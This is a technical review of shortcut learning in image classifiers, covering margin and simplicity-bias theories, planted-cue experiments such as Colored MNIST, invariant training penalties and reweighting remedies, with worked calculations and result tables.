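The conflicting images add to shape's weight and subtract from slant's. They have little effect at first because there are nine times as many of the others. After one step, a is 0.10 and b is 0.24, and the model gets every conflicting image wrong. As a result, p₂ rises to 0.65 while p₁ falls to 0.31, so the conflicting images have more influence on the next step. Slant's weight peaks at 0.60 after 13 steps and then declines. After about 50 steps, the model classifies the conflicting images correctly.

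| Steps | Shape, no conflicts | Slant, no conflicts | Shape, 10% conflicts | Slant, 10% conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 2.2 | 0.42 |

Slant's weight, b, eventually stops changing when 0.9p₁ equals 0.1p₂. For large margins p is close to e⁻ᵐ, which gives 6b = ln(0.9/0.1), or b = 0.37. Shape's weight keeps growing, so slant's share of the score shrinks towards zero. If half the images conflict, b stays at zero from the first step. These formulas don't include the number of images, so ten thousand images and ten million give the same weights if the proportion of conflicts is the same.

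This is too optimistic for real images, because the model's only inputs are slant and shape. A network trained on real images can also memorise individual examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied nearly the same model with 298 random numbers added to each input. Their shortcut had ten times the scale of the core feature and agreed with the label in 90 per cent of 1,000 training examples, while the core feature always agreed. The model fitted all its training examples, but on new examples it was right about 90 per cent of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent when it didn't. It had learned the shortcut and then used the random numbers to memorise the hundred or so exceptions.

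Puli and colleagues explain this through margins. When a flat boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Reaching a margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut puts the exceptions on the wrong side of the boundary, but adding up their random numbers, each multiplied by the sign of its example's label, gives weights that move them all back. With d inputs, these weights raise each exception's margin in proportion to d. They change the other examples' margins much less, because there the effect is a sum of random terms that grows only with √d. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core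 feature if the exceptions are few enough relative to d and the shortcut's scale is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) reached a related result in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Fitting only the few examples that conflict with the spurious feature takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. If the difference is large, the max-margin solution must give the spurious feature substantial weight, and if it is negligible, that weight must be small. Whether conflicting images help therefore depends on whether learning the core feature takes smaller weights than memorising those images.

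The slant example also shows why Puli and colleagues propose losses that discourage margins above a chosen level. If all images must have the same margin, then a + 3b = a − 3b, so b must be zero.

### Simplicity bias

A feature may also have an advantage over another on the same scale if it requires a simpler boundary. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets whose features differ in this way for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If one class has low values and the other has high values, a single threshold is enough. If the values alternate between the classes in five separate bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

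Networks trained on data with both a simple feature and complex ones relied on the simple one alone. Shah and colleagues showed this by shuffling the values of some features among the test examples and leaving the rest unchanged. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had almost no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The same kinds of network could learn the complex features, and reached 100 per cent accuracy with them when the simple feature was removed. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images that each combine a digit and an object.

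They also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. Their data have one feature that separates the classes with a single threshold, one that arranges them in three bands, and many random inputs. After training, the weights on the three-band feature have hardly moved from their initial values, while those on the simple feature are larger by a factor of roughly √d. This holds even if the simple feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the three-band feature does.

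The bias also persisted when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature could be right at most 95 per cent of the time and each complex one 100 per cent. Fully connected networks of six sizes got between 98 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples right but only about 95 per cent of the test examples. They had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, as in Puli and colleagues' model. Here the complex features fit the training data better than the simple one, so underdetermination can't be the whole explanation.

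The two groups seem to disagree about margins. Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the tendency towards large margins, whereas Shah and colleagues point out that a large-margin boundary would use all the features, and that trained networks end up with small margins instead. The difference comes partly from the data, since in Puli and colleagues' model the shortcut's scale makes it the easiest way to get a large margin. It also depends on where the margin is measured, because, as Pezeshki and colleagues note, a network can have a large margin in its hidden activations but a small one in the space of input images.

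### How many weight settings give each rule

Gradient descent may find simple rules because there are more ways to build them. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same rule. Scimeca and colleagues argue that rules based on simple cues occupy far more of the space of possible settings than rules based on complex cues, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Earlier work on randomly chosen weights suggests that the probability P(f) of obtaining a function f with complexity K(f) obeys roughly

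P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower this limit about a thousandfold. The formula sets only an upper limit, so it rules out common complex functions without guaranteeing that any particular simple function is common. It also describes random weights, and a trained network's weights are not random.

Scimeca and colleagues took networks that each classified by one cue, shifted all their weights by a random amount and retrained them on images in which every cue predicted the label. Networks that started with a colour rule returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that started with an orientation rule switched to colour after much smaller ones. Shape and scale fell in between, with shape withstanding larger shifts than scale. The experiment measures how much of the surrounding weight space leads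 back to each rule, which is closer to what matters in training than a count of the random weight settings that produce it.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by the size of the smallest network of a given design that could memorise the labels. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. No network they tried, up to 273,000 weights, fully memorised orientation. When a convolutional network could use any of the cues, it favoured them in the same order, although shape and scale swapped places in the retraining experiment. The orientation result has little bearing on pen strokes, because it concerns the rotation of whole triangles, squares and ellipses, whereas a single small filter can respond to the direction of a stroke.

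### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that accounts of feature strength often merge. Predictivity is how well a feature alone predicts the training labels. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Each of the paper's artificial examples contains a core feature z₁ and a shortcut feature z₂, drawn from normal distributions centred on yμ₁ and yμ₂ respectively, where y is the label. Predictivity here is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label, so μ = 1.28 gives 90 per cent and μ = 1.04 gives 85 per cent.

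Hermann and colleagues vary a feature's availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature by a constant before adding it to the input, as with the factor of three for slant. Nesting passes the feature through layers of a random non-linear network, so a classifier has to undo more processing to recover it. To measure shortcut bias, they compute how much more closely a network's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature, then subtract the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier. They subtract it because even the optimal classifier can give some weight to both features when the two are correlated and imperfect.

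Their networks could favour a shortcut that was right 85 per cent of the time over a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time, if the shortcut was amplified enough. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was much smaller in networks without non-linear units, and a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

The main theoretical result concerns very wide networks with two layers. Hermann and colleagues rescale each feature slightly and calculate how sensitive the network's prediction function is to the change. In a linear network, rescaling changes the size of this function but not its form, so the sensitivity is the same for both features. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, the function has two components, and rescaling shifts the balance between them. If a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications, the difference in sensitivity has the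 same sign as

a₂²μ₂² − a₁²μ₁²,

with a positive value meaning greater sensitivity to the shortcut. For equally predictive features, the more amplified one always wins. A shortcut with 85 per cent predictivity outweighs a core feature with 90 per cent once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as large.

That figure shows the direction of the difference, not its size. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so it may be tiny for small changes of scale. Most of their experiments used amplification ratios of 32 or more. The proof also replaces the network's kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each class is tightly clustered.

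Scale did not bias the linear model in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, but the linear model in the slant calculation gave slant nine tenths of the score, because the data were different. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments the classes overlap, so the logistic loss of a linear model has a single lowest point. Multiplying a feature by three divides its best weight by three, and the model gives the same answers. When slant and shape both predict every label, there is no single best pair of weights, and scale determines which pair gradient descent approaches. A linear model is therefore vulnerable to scale when the data are too narrow to determine the rule, while a non-linear network can be vulnerable even when the data do determine it.

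### Training examples as players in a game

These accounts mostly treat the optimiser as fixed. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, study how the outcome depends on whether each update uses the whole training set (full-batch training) or a small random part of it (mini-batch training). They assume that early training has already formed two separate subnetworks, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They model each training example as a player that pushes the weights in a direction that mainly strengthens one of the two subnetworks. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update, and in the next round more examples push in the direction with the higher payoff.

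Let C and S be the amounts of training the core and shortcut subnetworks have had so far, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how much they interfere. An example that pushes towards the core feature scores 1 + γS − C if the update strengthens the core subnetwork, and −γ times that amount if it strengthens the shortcut subnetwork. An example that pushes towards the shortcut scores 1 − S − γC if the update strengthens the shortcut subnetwork, and γ times that amount if it strengthens the core subnetwork.

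Suppose the shortcut has a head start, with S = 0.4 and C = 0.02, and let γ = 0.5. Each example gains 1.18 if all push towards the core feature, but only 0.59 if all push towards the shortcut. However, when all the others push towards the shortcut, an example that switches to the core feature loses 0.59. Switching increases its gain only when more than 57 per cent of the examples already push towards the core feature. Li and colleagues add rare random switches and prove that, under conditions like these, full-batch training almost always ends with every example pushing towards the shortcut.

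With mini-batches, an example's payoff depends on the others in its batch rather than on the whole population. If each batch holds only one example, each update follows that example's direction. An example that pushes towards the core feature then has a payoff of 1.18, compared with 0.59 for one that pushes towards the shortcut, so the core feature spreads. Li and colleagues prove that the core feature takes over for large enough training sets if its payoff is higher than the shortcut's. A further result is that random noise in the images can favour the shortcut, because the network lowers its loss by memorising noise instead of learning the core feature.

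On this account, batch size can also change which rule a network learns, even when the architecture and images stay the same. The evidence so far is modest. On digits whose colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time, full-batch training reached 97.10 per cent accuracy on an in-distribution test and mini-batch training reached 98.06 per cent. Colour alone would give 90 per cent, so both networks mostly relied on the digits themselves. To check that separate subnetworks exist, the researchers retrained the last layer with a penalty that favours using few units. They found three units for the digit and a different one for colour, but the penalty itself encourages this division. Small batches also cannot reliably prevent shortcut learning, since Shah and colleagues' networks ignored complex features under ordinary mini-batch training.

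### What counts as simple

Simplicity bias can explain why networks learn some features first only if "simple" is defined independently of what they learn first. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier studies for lacking a general definition of a feature and so relying on partly artificial datasets, where the features are obvious. They offer a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

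Shah and colleagues' count of linear pieces avoids this circular reasoning because anyone can compute it from the data before training a network. But the computation requires a list of features. That list is known for their artificial data, whereas an MNIST image is just 784 pixel values, so someone has to decide what counts as a feature, such as slant or the loop of a 9.

Scimeca and colleagues' measure, the size of the smallest network that can memorise the labels for a cue, works on any set of labelled images. Because it depends on networks, it is likely to give much the same information as testing which cue networks learn most easily, and a different family of models might rank the cues differently. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) treats complexity as relative to the model, and finds that it can differ between groups of images even when the dataset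 is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

A measure that depends on the network is not circular if it is taken before training, because the result of training could still contradict it. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could decode more accurately from the untrained network's hidden activations.

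In practice the measures often agree. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) compared copying one input bit with deciding whether the sum of four bits is odd. The sum task needs a larger network, more training steps and more data, whereas the single bit can be read from an untrained network with 98 per cent accuracy. The dispute matters more for features such as slant and stroke orientation, because there is no agreed list of such features and the measures could disagree.

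The reasoning is most circular in the definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues define a shortcut by how a trained model behaves on pairs of examples in which two features disagree, and prove that any model with an accuracy between 0 and 100 per cent has one. The proof uses the model's own answers as the feature. Under this definition every mistake is evidence of a shortcut, so the theorem is true but doesn't show whether a model relies on slant, colour or any other feature named in advance.

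### Predictions about variety

Despite these disputes, the theories make predictions about variety that an experiment could refute. If slant and shape agree in every image, adding more such images should not make a network switch from slant to shape, but adding images in which they conflict should. If there are too few of these, the network should memorise them, reaching perfect accuracy on the training set but scoring below chance on new conflicting images. Availability also implies that less variety in the spurious feature should weaken the shortcut. Shrinking the range of slants, say from 30 degrees either way to 10, should reduce a network's reliance on slant even if slant still predicts every label.

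The effect of more variety is less clear when the shortcut still works on every training example. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that more variety can be enough to steer a model away from the shortcut even then. The paper studies a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models. The model reads a sequence in which a special trigger symbol appears twice, and must output the symbol that followed the first trigger. In every training sequence, the number of random symbols before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore always in the middle of the sequence, so the model can either find the earlier trigger or just look at the middle position.

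Both rules fit all the training data. Which one the model learns depends on the variety of lengths. If a proportion q(ℓ) of the sequences have ℓ random symbols in each gap, Kawata and colleagues calculate

R = max(q(ℓ)/ℓ) / Σ(q(ℓ)/ℓ).

When all sequences have the same length, R is 1. With ten equally common gaps from 10 to 19 symbols, it is 0.14. If R is below a threshold, the model learns to find the trigger and can handle unequal gaps, but if R is above a second threshold of similar size, the model fails on some of them. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger symbols, so sequence lengths must vary more when there are more possible triggers.

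This happens because the middle of a 23-symbol sequence is a different position from the middle of a 25-symbol one, so the model has to learn the halfway rule separately for each length. But sequences of every length strengthen the trigger rule. The proof covers only a single large update to each of two sets of weights, and Kawata and colleagues give the model the identity of the previous symbol, which a transformer would normally need another layer to find. Their experiments showed a similar switch under ordinary training.

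This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that 249 additional predictive features made no difference. But those features left the simple one just as simple, whereas varied lengths replace one positional rule with many. Moving digits around the frame should work like varied lengths, because a rule about ink at certain pixels would need a separate version for each position. But adding random specks to each image would give the network more to memorise, so Puli and colleagues' theorem and Li and colleagues' result on noise both predict more reliance on the shortcut. An experiment that added the two kinds of variety separately, with the same number of images and the same spurious feature, could show whether variety helps in general or only when it makes the shortcut harder to learn.

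## Experiments that plant a false cue in the training images

Researchers who plant a false cue in the training images can check whether a network follows it with a conflict test, which uses images where the cue and the core feature point to different labels. If sevens were yellow and twos were blue in training, a network that calls a blue seven a two has followed the colour. Blue digits and sevens both appeared in training, so unfamiliarity is much less likely to cause mistakes on this test than on shifted or inverted digits.

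Experiments that plant a false cue can show that a network follows the cue even when the images also contain the core feature. But the researchers choose how well the cue predicts the label and how easy it is to extract, so these experiments can't show that unaltered MNIST contains a similar cue.

### Colour as the better predictor

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known dataset of this type, Colored MNIST, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers labelled the first group 0 and the second group 1, then switched the label of a random quarter of the images. They coloured each digit according to its resulting label, red for 1 and green for 0, but used the wrong colour for 20 per cent of the images in one part of the training set, 10 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test set. Colour therefore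 predicts the label well in training and points to the wrong label in most test images.

The table compares three networks with two simple rules, whose accuracy follows from these percentages.

| Rule or network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy, colours reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 85 | 10 |
| Digit alone, read perfectly | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
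| Invariant training | 70.8 | 66.9 |

After ordinary training, a fully connected network did far worse than guessing on the test images, so it had relied on colour. Its training accuracy was slightly higher than any rule based on colour and digit could reach on new images from the same source, presumably because the network had memorised some of the switched labels.

This result is often cited as a demonstration of shortcut learning, but it provides little evidence about simplicity bias. Because of the switched labels, the digit predicts the label correctly only 75 per cent of the time. When digit and colour disagree in training, the label matches the colour in about 65 per cent of cases, so following the colour is the best policy based on the training set alone. When the labels were correct and the colour matched them 90 per cent of the time, Li and colleagues' networks relied mostly on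 the digits. Colored MNIST shows that ordinary training follows the more predictive feature even if people regard it as irrelevant. A test of whether networks favour easy features needs a cue that predicts the label no better than the core feature does.

### A small and a large network on coloured digits

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, found that a more powerful network depended more on colour than a simpler one, although one might expect it to be better at recognising shape and so to depend on colour less. They gave each of the ten digits its own colour, with small random variations, and left the labels correct. They trained softmax regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixel values per digit, and ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers.

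| Training digits | Test digits | Softmax regression (%) | ResNet-56 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| Ordinary | Coloured | 89.9 | 96.9 |
| Coloured | Coloured | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| Coloured | Ordinary | 61.7 | 38.4 |

After training on coloured digits, the small model got 61.7 per cent of ordinary digits right on average, and the large one 38.4 per cent. Results varied a lot between the ten runs, with standard deviations of 8 and 13 percentage points, but the difference between the averages is almost five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

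Dagaev and colleagues don't explain this difference directly. For another experiment, in which ResNet-56 seemed more prone to shortcuts than a different deep network, they suggest its skip connections may be responsible. These connections carry information from early layers past later ones, so simple features such as colour can reach the output with little processing. This can't explain the result for coloured digits, because softmax regression has no intermediate processing and yet lost less accuracy.

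A more plausible explanation is that softmax regression is worse at identifying colour. A weighted sum that ignores the ink's position depends only on the total red, green and blue in the image, and a thin, bright digit can have the same totals as a thick, dark one. Softmax regression would therefore make some errors if it used colour alone, and training would keep strengthening the weights that detect shape. A deep network can separate colour from the amount of ink, which brings its loss close to zero and leaves little gradient for learning shape, as in gradient starvation. Softmax regression scored 97.0 per cent on coloured digits and the deep network 99.9 per cent, which fits this explanation, as does Hermann and colleagues' finding that shortcut bias grew with the number of layers.

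The ordinary digits also do not test a conflict between colour and shape, because they have no colour that points to a wrong label. White ink may have been unfamiliar to ResNet-56, and some of its errors may be arbitrary. Swapping the colours among the digits would have shown how often each model follows colour.

Dagaev and colleagues propose comparing a small model with a large one to check for possible shortcuts. If the small model does nearly as well, the dataset may contain a shortcut that both can learn. The two models were 8.8 percentage points apart on ordinary digits but only 2.9 apart on coloured ones. The comparison was informative here because the researchers had both versions of the dataset. With only one version, they would not have known how small a gap suggests a shortcut, and a small gap can also mean that the task is easy.

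### Cues that compete on nearly equal terms

Shah and colleagues tested simplicity bias more directly by stacking pairs of images. In one class, a handwritten 0 from MNIST sits above a car from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. In the other class, a 1 sits above a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle is enough to tell the classes apart. Four large convolutional networks all reached 100 per cent accuracy. Replacing the digits at random lowered their accuracy to chance, while replacing the vehicles did not change their answers and barely changed the scores that determined those answers.

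These networks could recognise the vehicles. One of them, GoogLeNet, got 95.4 per cent right when it trained on the vehicles alone. Since that is short of 100 per cent, the digits were slightly more predictive than the vehicles as well as much simpler. The small difference in predictivity probably matters little, because Shah and colleagues found the same bias in artificial data when the simple feature was less predictive.

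Because the scores did not change, the networks were as confident as before when given a 0 above a truck, so their confidence would not alert users to the conflict. For the same reason, small changes to the image can mislead the networks if the changes fall in the right place. When Shah and colleagues computed a single small pattern that changes the answers for many different images, 99.3 per cent of it lay in the digit half.

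The effect also occurs with ten classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each of the ten digits with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes during training, then tested the network on random pairs. The network's answers matched the digit about 99 per cent of the time.

The joined images contain only two competing features, each in a different part of the image. Scimeca and colleagues compared several cues in the same object. They trained networks only on the combinations in which all the cues agree, then tested them on every combination. For each cue, they calculated the share of combinations in which the network's answer matched that cue. With three colours and three shapes, a network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent for colour and 33 per cent for shape, because colour and shape agree in three of the nine combinations.

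On images of simple geometric objects, a fully connected network and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) came close to this extreme, scoring nearly 100 per cent on colour and 33 per cent on every other cue. ResNet-20, a convolutional network, also favoured colour but learned something about the other cues. Since very different designs and repeated runs all favoured colour, the preference can't be specific to one architecture.

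Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. The possible cues were ethnicity, gender and age, each with two values, and all the networks favoured them in that order. No single cue accounted for all of the networks' correct answers on the combinations they had trained on, so Scimeca and colleagues infer that the networks may also have used an unlabelled cue. But the experiment measures reliance on single cues well and on mixtures poorly, and a network could get the same kind of result by combining the three known cues. A network that took a majority vote of the three would be right whenever they all agree, but its answers would match each cue in only 75 per cent of all combinations.

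In both experiments, the researchers chose the cues and made them agree perfectly, which rarely happens by accident. MNIST itself has features of different complexity that predict the same label, such as ink at a given pixel and the arrangement of strokes, though it has no second image beside each digit. The experiments make it plausible that networks favour the easier features in MNIST, but do not show which features those are.

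### Training on several environments

The simplest remedy for a planted colour is to remove it. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, converting the images to greyscale gave a test accuracy of 73.0 per cent, close to the limit of 75. This requires knowing exactly what the cue is. Invariant training does not require this knowledge, but it does need training data from several environments, or groups of images collected under different conditions. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. In Colored MNIST, the two parts of the training set are the environments. Colour predicts the label correctly 80 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other, while the digit does so 75 per cent of the time in both.

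The practical version of the method multiplies the network's score by a number w and checks, in each environment, whether the loss would fall if w moved away from 1. With R_e for the loss in environment e, training minimises the sum over environments of

R_e + λ (dR_e/dw at w = 1)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a network gives every red digit the score s and every green digit −s. If colour is right with probability p, the derivative of the logistic loss is

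s (σ(s) − p), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Apart from the useless score s = 0, this is zero only when the network's confidence σ(s) equals p. No single s can give both 0.8 and 0.9, so a rule based on colour always incurs a penalty. A rule based on the digit can avoid the penalty with s = 1.1, which gives a confidence of 0.75, the right value in both environments.

The best compromise for a colour rule is a confidence of 0.85, which gives an average loss of 0.42 and an average squared derivative of 0.0075. The digit rule has a higher loss, 0.56, but no penalty, so its total is lower once λ exceeds about 19. A rule that mixes the two is harder to eliminate. Adding a little colour to the digit rule lowers the loss in proportion to the amount added but raises the penalty only in proportion to the square of that amount, so some colour remains at any finite λ, and λ must be very large to make it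 negligible. *Fishr* (Rame, Dancette and Cord, 2021) reports that the original experiment used a λ of about 91,000, switched on after a warm-up period. These values came from a random search over 50 combinations of settings.

Invariant training raised test accuracy from 17.1 to 66.9 per cent, about nine tenths of the improvement from using greyscale images. The method did not require anyone to identify colour as the problem, but it did require training environments in which the reliability of colour differed. Splitting the training set at random would not produce such environments, because colour would be equally reliable in both halves. Arjovsky and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and requires many more environments than the two they used in this experiment.

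Later experiments suggest that this success was fragile. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also tested versions of Colored MNIST in which colour, rather than the digit, has the stable relation to the label. The method's failures were more visible there, although exchanging the two roles should have made little difference if the method selected whatever is stable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another set of coloured digits, with two colours for each label, and tried two ways of defining the environments. Neither gave better results than ordinary training, although greyscale images solved the problem completely. If each label had its own colours, though, colour would have predicted the label equally well in every environment, and no method that looks for stable relations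 could have rejected it.

### Thirteen methods and a reversed marker

Researchers have since proposed many other penalties for differences between environments. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, developed a theory of how these penalties act and tested thirteen methods on MNIST. In their simplest model, a feature passes through two weights, one in the hidden layer and one in the output layer. The product of the two, β, measures how strongly the output depends on the feature. After training, its size is

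|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Here a measures how well the feature predicts the label, γ measures how much the feature's behaviour differs between environments, and m measures how sharply the loss curves. The penalty strengths are μ for an ordinary penalty on large weights, λ₂ for a penalty on the hidden weight, and λ₄ for a penalty on the product.

For example, let a be 0.7, μ 0.2, and m and γ both 1. Without either penalty, β is 0.5. Setting λ₂ to 2.25 reduces β to exactly zero, but setting λ₄ to 2.25 only reduces it to 0.15, and no finite λ₄ removes the feature entirely. For a core feature with the same a but a γ of 0.01, setting λ₂ to 2.25 only reduces β from 0.50 to 0.49. A penalty can therefore remove a shortcut and keep the core feature, provided the core feature behaves almost identically in all environments. The penalty in Colored MNIST acts mainly on the product,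 which agrees with the calculation that some colour always remains.

Like Colored MNIST, the MNIST experiment used two classes and switched 25 per cent of the labels, but it replaced colour with a bright marker in the top left corner. The marker filled only blank pixels, so it never covered a digit. Its presence or absence matched the label about 85 per cent of the time across four training environments and 15 per cent of the time in the test. Wang and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a random image of one class gets a higher score than a random image of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and reading every digit perfectly would give 0.75 because of the switched labels.

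They built the four environments in two ways. In one version, all four contained the same digit images with the same switched labels and differed only in their markers. In the other, each contained different images, matched for digit and general appearance. The table shows ordinary training and two of the better methods. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, and Fishr penalises differences between environments in how much the gradients of individual images vary. Marker response is the average change in a network's score when the marker appears, relative to the change under ordinary training. Digit AUC measures how well the network ranks images by their true class, using the average of its scores with and without the marker.

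| Digits in the four environments | Method | Marker response | Digit AUC | AUC with reversed marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | V-REx | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |

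Ordinary training produced a digit AUC of 0.977, so the network had learned to recognise the digits very well. It failed the reversed test because the marker affected its score more than the digit did. A network can therefore use a shortcut and still learn the core feature. In Shah and colleagues' joined images, one feature alone could bring the loss to zero. Here neither feature could, so training could keep lowering the loss by improving both.

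With the same digits in every environment, the best methods came close to the limit of 0.75. With different digits, they did only slightly better than guessing, even though they had greatly reduced the marker response and kept most of the digit AUC. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty had also reduced the differences in score between digits, so even a weak response to the marker could change the ranking. The environments with different digits also had only a quarter as many images each, so the lower result may be partly due to sample size. Still, this version is more realistic, since separate hospitals or cameras don't supply the same images with only the shortcut changed.

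The methods also need the right penalty strength. In the version with the same digits, V-REx worked well at a strength of 30,000 and Fishr at 30 million. When the penalty was too strong, several methods produced models that used neither the marker nor the digits. Accuracy on an in-distribution test can't guide the choice of strength, because using the marker improves it. To choose well, someone has to suspect a shortcut and have data in which it fails.

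### Remedies that need no environments

If nobody has recorded where the images came from, a remedy must find the shortcut from the images and labels alone. Standard ways of making networks more reliable don't do this. Shah and colleagues combined the predictions of several independently trained networks, and also trained networks to resist small, misleading changes to the input. On their datasets, the models still ignored all the complex features. Combining predictions can't help much if all the networks use the same shortcut.

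Dagaev and colleagues' remedy relies on the idea that a very small network can learn little except shortcuts. They first train a small network, then train the large one with each image's loss multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the small network gave to the correct label. The loss on an image with p = 0.60 therefore gets forty times the weight of the loss on an image with p = 0.99.

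They tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, planting a cue in 30 per cent of the training images. In one experiment, the cue was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In another, it was a faint pattern of noise. After ordinary training, the large network did very well on test images with the usual cue but badly on images with the opposite class's cue. When it was trained with the small network's weights, its accuracy was similarly high on both and on images without a cue, where it was only slightly lower than after ordinary training. Weights from a large network worked much less well. A simple classifier that used each image's weight to predict whether it had a line was 91.5 per cent accurate with the small network's weights and 70.0 per cent accurate with the large network's. Calling every image normal would also be 70 per cent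 accurate, since that share of the images had no cue.

This method can be used without identifying the cue, but it needs many training images that lack it. If every image contained the cue, as in the coloured digits, the small network would classify nearly all of them with high confidence. The method divides the weights by their total within each batch, so reducing them all equally would change nothing. The small network must also be too weak to learn the core feature, and no general procedure guarantees a suitable choice of network. A single weighted sum per digit already gets about 90 per cent right on MNIST, so such a method could easily reduce the influence of good examples there.

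Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to overcome a cue that is present in every image. The method trains a network several times on the same data and each time prevents it from using the most important directions from earlier rounds. To find these directions, it applies singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. After each round it stores the three strongest input directions of every layer in a matrix V. Then it starts again with new random weights and changes each gradient ∇W to

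∇W (I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the update that lies along the stored directions, and the method does the same to the weights themselves.

Yunis tested this on Shah and colleagues' joined images with a small fully connected network. After the first round, swapping the digits between classes changed nearly every answer, while swapping the vehicles changed almost none. The strongest directions in the first layer detected digits. In later rounds, the answers followed the vehicle in more than 70 per cent of the images where digit and vehicle disagreed. Two other training methods that should favour less prominent features did not achieve this. One of them treated all the weights as one long list when it removed earlier directions, so a new direction could easily satisfy the restriction without representing anything new.

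The later networks relied on the vehicles but did not necessarily recognise them well. Yunis trained a probe to tell cars from trucks using the hidden activations of five networks at a time. Its accuracy was 65.1 per cent for networks from early rounds and 69.3 per cent for those from late rounds, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The reported uncertainty of the later figure is 3.9 percentage points, almost as large as the improvement. The networks' accuracy on new images from the training source also fell in later rounds as the digits became harder to use. The method needs no information about the cue, but its user needs some to decide which round to keep, because ordinary validation would select the first round, which uses only the digits.

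The method also gave no clear benefit for larger networks. Yunis trained groups of networks on small versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and tested how useful their hidden activations were for classifying a different set of photographs. Groups trained with the restriction reached 30.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 29.8 per cent for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. The restricted networks seemed to learn much the same features in a different arrangement. Directly penalising similar hidden activations raised accuracy to 35.7 per cent, but these photographs contained no planted cue, so the networks may have gained from learning a wider range of features without overcoming any shortcut.

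## Edge orientation in the filters of digit networks

Researchers can look at a network's weights to find out which features it learns from unaltered digits, whereas planted cues show how it uses a feature they chose. The first layer of a convolutional network is the easiest place to start because its filters act directly on pixels. But a network has dozens of filters, and training a second network on the same digits from different starting weights produces different ones. A few filters from one network are therefore weak evidence of which patterns are typical.

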